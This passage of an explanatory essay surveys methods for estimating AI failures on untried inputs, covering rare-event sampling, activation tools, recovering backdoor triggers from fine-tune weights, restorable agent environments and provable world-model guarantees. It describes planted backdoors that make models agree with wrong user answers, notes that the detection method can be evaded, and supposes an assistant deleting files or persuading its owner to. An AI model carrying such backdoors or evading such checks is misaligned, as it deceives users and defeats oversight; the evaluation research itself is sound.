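| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both approaches beat plain sampling. Importance sampling did best on average, though two-part extrapolation beat the random walk on Spanish text in all three models. Even the best estimates were rough, since a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate that is 11 times too high or about four times too low.

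These results don't show how much of the gain came from the weights. People can also search without gradients for prompts that produce a given output, and Wu and Hilton note that any such search can be used for importance sampling if its probabilities can be computed. They didn't test a gradient-free search for comparison.

Importance sampling also depends on the search succeeding. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit summary. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, but the chance of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They therefore remain interested in extrapolation. However, its accuracy stopped improving when they gave it many more runs, because the method wrongly assumes the two parts are independent.

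### Computing an average from the weights alone

Someone with the weights can sometimes work out a network's average output without running it. For example, suppose the XOR network's inputs, x1 and x2, are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. Their sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 2.
2. A standard formula gives the average of ReLU for such a number. The average is 0.5642 for h1 and 0.1996 for h2.
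3. The average of y is therefore 0.5642 − 2 × 0.1996 = 0.165.

Getting this figure by sampling, with a typical error of 0.001, would take about 170,000 runs.

The calculation is exact because the network has only one hidden layer. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the values that reach a second hidden layer no longer follow a bell curve. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) account for this by tracking *cumulants*, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order ones describe how much each value varies and how pairs of values vary together. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. Both this work and Wu and Hilton's come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

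The method carries the cumulants forward from the inputs, one layer at a time. An exact rule gives their new values after each multiplication by the weights. At each ReLU, the method approximates the function with the leading terms of a series. The estimate is the average at the last layer. Tracking higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks, but takes more computation.

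Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs for a typical error of ε. In a network with *n* units per layer, each run takes about *n*² operations, so the total number of operations grows as *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that with their best method it grows only as *n*/ε². The proof applies to wide networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when the required error is small.

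In tests on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, the method needed about 1,000 times fewer operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times fewer with four. With eight hidden layers, it started to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the method is often slower than sampling in practice, even when it uses fewer operations, because nobody has seriously optimised it for the hardware.

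The method was especially good at estimating rare outputs. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a value in the final layer would exceed 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the model. Its typical error was under 30% even for events that occur about once in 570,000 runs. Plain sampling with 5,695 runs does worse than guessing zero when an event is rarer than one in 5,695.

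### Why trained networks are harder

All of these networks were untrained, with random weights. In a wide random network, the values at each layer stay close to a bell curve, so a few orders of cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular higher-order patterns important, and the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply that information as extra "advice", updated at every step of training.

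Wu and colleagues conjecture that a calculation of this kind can match any other way of estimating an average, including sampling, if it is given a record of how training selected the weights. So even if this optimistic conjecture is true, the finished weights alone may not be enough. In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used their method to train one network to imitate another. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees hold only for random networks.

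Another obstacle is that the calculation starts from a formula for the distribution of inputs, such as a bell curve, but a developer has only a collection of users' prompts. Wu and colleagues leave open how to start from examples. Wu and Hilton suggest that, for their own methods, a second model could generate the inputs.

Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it solves simple, randomly generated mathematics problems, so they have to run it and count. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, which include finding explanations of trained models automatically, before AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete.

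### Rare replies to a known prompt

Activations can also make sampling more efficient by showing which runs are worth continuing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate how often a single prompt leads to a rare kind of reply. The method still samples all the text from the original model with its usual probabilities.

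1. Start many replies to the prompt, each standing for an equal share of the probability.
2. After a few tokens, pause and put similar partial replies into groups.
3. Copy replies in small groups and thin out large ones, so that each group has about the same number. Divide each group's total share equally among its replies.
4. Continue writing and repeat. At the end, add up the shares of the replies that show the rare behaviour.

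Suppose there are 1,000 partial stories, and ten of them, which together stand for 1% of the probability, look as if they could turn toxic. The method copies those ten until there are 500, each standing for 0.002%, and thins the other 990 down to 500. If five of the 500 copies turn toxic and none of the other stories do, the estimate is 5 × 0.002% = 0.01%. The estimate is correct on average however the method forms the groups, but poor groups make it noisier.

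Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters. In more than a million ordinary samples, one of their prompts had led to a toxic story about 12.4 times per million. The table gives the average estimate from 14,336 samples, and an efficiency figure that is above 1 if the method needs fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

| How the method grouped partial stories | Estimate, per million | Efficiency |
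|---|---|---|
| Activations of layer 4, later a toxicity score | 12.9 | 2.16 |
| Activations of layer 3 and the last layer, later the score | 12.5 | 2.02 |
| Activations of layer 3, later the score | 11.9 | 1.01 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 18.6 | 0.38 |
| At random | 21.4 | 0.18 |

The method never analyses the weights and can run without them, with only the toxicity score. But on this prompt, the score-only version did worse than plain sampling. Early in a story, the activations already contain some signs of what is coming, while the text gives few. An evaluator needs the weights or the developer's help to record activations.

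Activations also helped with Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model. For the three kinds of harmful request that Liu and colleagues report in detail, the average estimates were off by 14–26% with activations and by 32–61% with the score alone. The harmful replies in these tests weren't very rare, at 0.25% to 3.8%, so plain sampling with the same 1,024 samples would also have found some. A twofold saving in sampling for a rare reply is useful, but only for a prompt the evaluator already has.

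### Predicting what an edited prompt would do

Editing a known prompt produces an input the model has not been run on. If activations show why the model behaved as it did on the original prompt, they should help to predict the effect of the edit. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using CHIVE, a system that generates the test questions automatically.

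1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent makes 5–15 edits to the prompt. For each one, it collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. An independent judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma kept making the same coding error. The investigator suspected that misleading parameter names caused it, in which case renaming the parameters should prevent it. Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured effects of the edits and didn't treat the explanations as ground truth.

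They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make up to five queries to one of three tools for reading the studied model's activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into separate features.

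Across two models and three families of predictor, none of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, and further attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better didn't help. In the coding case, one tool revealed what the model was trying to do, but elsewhere the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually described the prompt feature and the behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never showed whether one caused the other. Activation oracles may also fail to detect some behaviours, since MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that oracles trained on a model with an unwanted behaviour became worse at detecting it.

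Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who could sample the model could have got the right answer by running the edit. Anthropic usually uses these tools where that check isn't available, often to ask what a model believed. Most of the behaviours in the test were also simpler than the ones Anthropic investigates in its system cards. The researchers still think the tools can be valuable, but say the lack of any gain on simple cases is not encouraging for harder ones. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools only as suggestive evidence.

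The same data were more useful for training. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at it, including at predicting whether removing a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" would change their answer, although their training data contained no questions of that kind.

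Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, obtained a similar result with a separate forecaster. It reads one written chain of reasoning and predicts how removing each part of the prompt would affect the answer. It was trained on ten runs of the studied model on each original prompt and ten on each shortened one. The forecaster beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning, at less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing cost. To perform well, it had to start from the studied model's own weights. The weights were useful even though nobody interpreted them, but the forecaster still had to learn from many runs of the model.

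### Reading a trigger from the weights

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger without running the suspect model.

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the backdoored versions, an eighth of the training examples began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and taught the model to agree with the user's suggestion. Other examples began with similar phrases, such as "Basalt ledger:", but had correct answers. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases could therefore flag a harmless phrase instead of the trigger.

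1. Subtract the weights of a trusted fine-tuned version from those of the suspect. The difference shows what is peculiar to the suspect's training.
2. Run the trusted base model, from which the suspect was made, on every token in the vocabulary. Record what each early layer typically receives for that token.
3. Multiply the difference in weights by these recorded values. A large result means that the suspect's training changed how the layer responds to that token.
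4. Compare each token's result with its usual range among clean fine-tuned versions.
5. Take each token's highest score across the layers and report the top token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

The comparison in step 4 is essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Suppose "the" scores 50 in the suspect model, while clean versions average 49 with a standard deviation of 2. Its score is then only half a standard deviation above normal. If "ledger" scores 12 against a clean average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, it is eight standard deviations above normal and ranks first. In a test on three backdoors, the method found a trigger token every time with this comparison and never without it.

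Khilar fixed the main method in advance and applied it to 14 backdoored models with six trigger phrases between them. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the token the method ranked first, out of about 50,000, was part of the trigger.

One token isn't the whole phrase, so the auditor still has to run the model to confirm the backdoor, but has far fewer phrases to try. A dictionary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and only about 100,000 of them contain "ledger".

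The method needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. The counted results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters, all trained on one artificial task with fixed two-word triggers. Khilar notes that another method of detecting backdoors from weights worked perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but poorly at 7 billion. An attacker who understands Khilar's method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The method finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind it, since the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its original value.

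Khilar didn't directly compare the method with methods that run the suspect model. One such method, from earlier work that Khilar cites, detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Khilar's result therefore shows that weights can reveal something about an untried input, but not that reading them works better than a well-designed search.

### Finding failures and ruling them out

For trained language models, these methods are better at showing that a failure exists than at showing that none does. If a gradient search or a reading of the weights points to a suspicious prompt, a developer can run the model on it to check whether it fails. If importance sampling finds no failures, its estimate is zero, but the search may have been too weak to find any. For these models, none of the methods can lower the upper bound on the failure rate set by clean tests while offering a similar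 guarantee.

Reading a network's internals has also worked best where researchers planted what they were looking for. Khilar planted the triggers, and Karvonen and colleagues chose three tools that had helped in earlier tests on models with behaviours planted by fine-tuning. The same tools added nothing when the behaviours had arisen on their own. Activations did help Liu and colleagues with unplanted behaviour, but only for known prompts. An assistant that deletes files whenever the disk is nearly full has no trigger phrase to find, and there may be no version without this behaviour to compare it with.

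So far, knowing the weights of large trained models has only modestly reduced uncertainty about how they behave on untried inputs. This may change, since the limit seems to come from current methods. The cryptographic results mentioned earlier apply only to weights that an attacker has constructed to hide something. Even with better methods, estimating a failure rate would require an input distribution, which the weights don't supply.

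## Whether an environment can be specified as fully as a network

An input distribution describes people and systems outside the network, which are usually the hardest part to know. But many AI agents work in software environments. If an engineer can save and restore the state of such an environment, they can run it forward from any point with a different action, as they can with the network. The environment may then be known as fully as the weights.

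### Restoring a simulated office

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) introduces a simulated back office for an online retailer to measure how well one language model can repair another's mistake. In the simulation, an agent reads documents, issues refunds, cancels orders, adjusts stock and emails customers. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and a program checks the final state, down to the cent for refunds.

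1. Show the second model a recorded run and tell it that the agent failed.
2. The second model picks one step and proposes one replacement action.
3. Rerun the recorded actions up to that step, checking that the environment returns exactly the same results as before.
4. Carry out the replacement and let the original agent finish the task alone. Do this five times.
5. Do the same five times with the agent's own action instead of the replacement.
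6. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

Without step 5, successes that happened by chance would be attributed to the second model. When Canale and Soulis restarted the agents at a random step with their own actions, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded, although every original run had failed.

Thirteen models each examined 62 failed runs. Their repairs raised the success rate by 32.3 to 51.3 percentage points, but five of the runs were not repaired by any model. The models' ranking means little, because no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5, which came last, gained 15.2 points when it was allowed to reason for longer.

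In one run, the agent failed because the check rejected its email to a customer about late deliveries. The table shows three of the proposed repairs.

| Replacement action | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Issue a different refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

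In the last row, the agent repeated its original refund in exactly the same environment and went on to succeed three times out of five. The recorded run had failed, so the difference came from the agent's sampling, which was fresh each time. A replay with the original random numbers would have failed every time.

The method therefore measures the average effect of an action from a given point, not what would have happened in the recorded run. The environment is exact and all the remaining randomness is in the agent, which is the reverse of the usual situation. For the email, the two questions may have the same answer, because if the new email always leads to success, it would also have done so in the recorded run, whatever the sampling noise was. But five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

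Better records could close this gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which produced 41 of the 62 failures, is an open-weight model, so someone who ran it in a deterministic mode and saved its random numbers could replay both the agent and the office exactly.

Even with an exact environment, a supervisor still has to work out which action to change. In a second test, models watched runs as they unfolded, without knowing which would fail, and could replace one irreversible action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs raised success by 45.2 points when it studied the failed runs afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it watched the same runs live. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between them. Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, so the agent still made the later decision and could repeat its mistake.

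### Restoring real software

Canale and Soulis designed their office to be restorable, but real software often isn't. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used restored environments to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix reported faults in real software projects. Their method picks up to four uncertain decisions in each training run. For each decision, it restores the project to that point, has the model take a different action and lets it continue. If the original run passes the final tests and the alternative fails, the original action gets credit.

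After 40 hours of training on the same hardware, the model solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training. The restored runs took up 133 of the 321 GPU-hours.

Before training, Li and colleagues ran each task's known correct solution three times and discarded the task if the test results differed. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another. In the first collection, common causes of differing results were tests that depended on the order of items in a set or on the time zone. The filter can miss inconsistent tests. A test that fails at random one time in ten would give the same result in all three runs about 73% of the time.

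Some tasks also contacted outside servers. Li and colleagues recorded the servers' replies while the correct solution ran, then played them back during training. If the model sent a request that wasn't in the recording, they excluded the task. In the case of the deleted file, the log contains no reply from the backup server, and the investigator can't choose another case instead.

To test how much imperfect replay matters, the researchers deliberately replaced some replayed results with results from other reruns. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after a shorter training run. With ordinary training, the model solved 33.4% after a run of this length.

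| Share of replayed steps altered | One alternative per decision | Average of two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| 5% | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 34.8 | 35.4 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The results suggest that training can tolerate occasional random errors. Averaging doesn't correct a consistent error, such as a sandbox server always being available when the real one often isn't. The benefit can also disappear if restoring and replaying use too many resources. When Li and colleagues quadrupled the resources these steps needed without raising the overall limit, the result fell to 33.2%, slightly below ordinary training.

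### Why a complete recording isn't enough

An engineer who can't restore an environment may still have a detailed record of it. Rovai (2026), in *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning*, worked out when such a record is enough to tell whether an event would have happened without a particular object. The log must contain every relevant event, events with no link to the object must not depend on it, and removing the object must not cause any new interactions. If these conditions hold, the engineer can trace the event's history back through the log and check whether the object appears in that history.

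The last condition often fails. Suppose a ball knocks a cube off course. Without the ball, the cube might have hit a cylinder, but the log contains no such collision.

Rovai tested the method on CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects, using exact records of the objects' paths and collisions. It answered 99.86% of questions about which events led to an observed collision. On questions about what would have happened without one of the objects, it scored 59.85%, even with a rule of thumb for guessing new collisions. A neural network that had learned how the objects move scored 75.6%. An investigator needs the rules of the environment as well as its history to answer a counterfactual about new interactions.

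### Guarantees relative to a world model

Where nobody can restore the environment, engineers can try to write a model of it and prove that the AI system is safe according to that model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this for safety-critical systems. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain;
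- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so the approach can work even if nobody understands the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

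| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world left implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Causal models produced by machine learning and tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
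| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

A language model that invents tool results, as in OpenAI's simulations, belongs at level 1.

A world model can be simpler than the AI system that acts in it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. The rules don't determine what the opponent will do, but a verifier can treat every legal move as possible.

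### Allowing for more than can happen

*Over-approximation* means treating more behaviour as possible than can really occur. If a property holds for every behaviour in the larger set, it also holds for the real ones, so nobody has to know which of them will occur.

Suppose a driverless car follows another car at 20 metres per second. It takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second.

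1. It travels 10 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop.
2. If the car in front could stop instantly, a safe gap would be 50 metres.
3. If the car in front can slow by at most 8 metres per second every second, it travels at least 25 metres before it stops. A gap of 25 metres is then enough.

One calculation covers every way the driver in front might brake within that limit. The looser assumption in step 2 is safer but doubles the gap, which may be impractical in a city. No following distance is safe if the model allows a third car to cut in a few metres ahead at any moment.

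Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) write in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that over-approximation, which models the environment as allowing more behaviour than it really does, has worked well for software such as device drivers, where the boundary between the system and its environment is well defined. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they write, it may be impossible even to list the variables a model would need. Even if engineers could list them, a model that allows too much behaviour would produce so many false reports of faults that the verification would be useless in practice.

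As a remedy, Seshia and colleagues suggest looking for assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the system can check while it runs. The car could, for example, measure the speeds of nearby vehicles and slow down when one violates the proof's assumptions. They had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases. The system may also detect a broken assumption too late to prevent harm.

### The dispute over world models

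The objection is stronger for biology than for traffic. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI system that designs DNA and must prove that the risk of harm from each sequence is below a set limit. The world model would have to predict how the resulting molecules or viruses affect human bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Someone would have to measure those facts, which vary from one body to another.

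A related objection is that the proof only moves the problem, because engineers now have to find out whether the world model is accurate enough instead of whether the system is safe. The proof can't show that the model is accurate, because the model is one of its premises. If the model leaves out the way a sequence causes harm, the sequence can be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model.

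A safety guarantee can account for doubts about the model of the environment. If the model is wrong with probability at most *e* at each step, a system that is proved safe for *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, which is a reason to approve a system for short periods and then check it again. But someone still has to estimate *e*, which is hardest when the model may be missing whole variables.

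Second, they argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate enough models are possible. This is a reasonable reply for planned harm, but it doesn't apply to accidents, since an assistant can delete the wrong file without modelling anything accurately.

Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them more easily. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it does not justify calling the result a guarantee about the world.

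### A rule that holds whatever the environment does

Some safety rules need no model of the world, because they concern only the system's own actions. Suppose a small program, the *gate*, sits between the assistant and the disk. The assistant can delete a file only through the gate, and the gate allows this only if the backup server's last message reported that it had copied the file. There are two rules we might want to prove:

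- **Rule A:** the assistant never deletes a file unless the server has reported a successful copy.
- **Rule B:** the assistant never deletes a file unless a copy really exists.

| Server's message | Does a copy exist? | Gate | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | Allows deletion | Holds | Holds |
| Success | No | Allows deletion | Holds | Broken |
| Disk full | No | Blocks deletion | Holds | Holds |
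| Timeout | Yes | Blocks deletion | Holds | Holds |
| Timeout | No | Blocks deletion | Holds | Holds |

Rule A holds in every row. It would hold for any other message, network weights or prompt, because the gate checks the message itself. This is a level 5 guarantee about the assistant's actions, provided the gate works as designed and there is no other way to delete a file.

Rule B fails in the second row. The message is the same in the first two rows, so any gate that reads only the message, however sophisticated, must either allow deletion in both or block it in both. If it blocks both, Rule B holds but the assistant can never delete anything.

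To keep Rule B and still allow deletions, the engineer has to assume something about the server, for example that it never falsely reports success. That assumption removes the second row. The gate can also test the assumption by downloading the copy and comparing it with the original before allowing the deletion, though a match wouldn't show that the server will still have the copy next week.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with narrow guarantees of this kind, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If a panel of biologists supplies a list of approved sequences, the machine only has to reject everything else, and the proof doesn't need a model of the human body. The panel still needs biology to decide which sequences belong on the list, but it can do that in advance, and the proof covers only the machine.

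Gates work best where doing nothing is safe, as when blocking a deletion leaves the file in place. Blocking a steering command can cause a crash, so Dalrymple and colleagues say that a system such as a car needs a trustworthy backup controller that can bring it to a safe state.

A gate also has to recognise the harmful action. It can easily detect a delete command, but an ordinary-looking request might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule that out, the engineer would need to know about software that the gate never inspects.

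These differences suggest a rough way to sort deployments.

| Deployment | What engineers have | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent in a sealed sandbox | A state they can restore | The effect of a changed action, by running it |
| File assistant behind a gate | Full control over one kind of action | Rules about that action, whatever the environment does |
| Car on a public road | Physical limits on how others can move | Safety for as long as those limits hold |
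| Assistant with free access to people and the internet | Records of past use | Estimates, which may not hold for future use |

A product can appear in more than one row. For example, a coding agent may work in a sandbox and then release its code to customers, whose reactions nobody can reset.

### Other people and other AI systems

People are hard to include in a world model because an accurate model of human behaviour would be extremely complex. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a model would amount to a generally intelligent AI, and they doubt that it could be easy to understand. They suggest specifying the set of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe whichever of those things they do.

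Specifying the range of possible user behaviour is manageable for drivers, because physics limits how a car can move. It is much harder for chatbot users, who can type anything, so the range includes every possible prompt. Reducing uncertainty about the environment then means searching through untested inputs.

People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers becoming more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them, which could invalidate a failure rate measured over a million safe miles. A proof that allows for aggressive driving would still hold. Attackers can also invalidate a measured rate, and they look for whatever a proof left out.

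An AI system can also cause harm through people without taking a forbidden action. An assistant that can't delete a file might send its owner a message that persuades them to delete it. A gate on messages could rule this out only by predicting how the owner would react.

Another AI system can be easier to specify than a person. If a developer has the weights, instructions and random numbers for two agents, they can compute a conversation between them as exactly as they can replay either one alone. But the other agent usually belongs to another company, which keeps the weights private and may update them at any time. Canale and Soulis had this problem with their own agents, because they could keep the open-weight models fixed but not the models they reached through companies' servers.

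A further difficulty with using one AI system to check another is that both may make the same mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that if two safeguards fail independently, each at most once in *n* cases, both fail together at most once in *n*² cases. If each fails once in a thousand cases, both would fail together once in a million. But two copies of the same model that make the same mistakes would still fail together once in a thousand cases.
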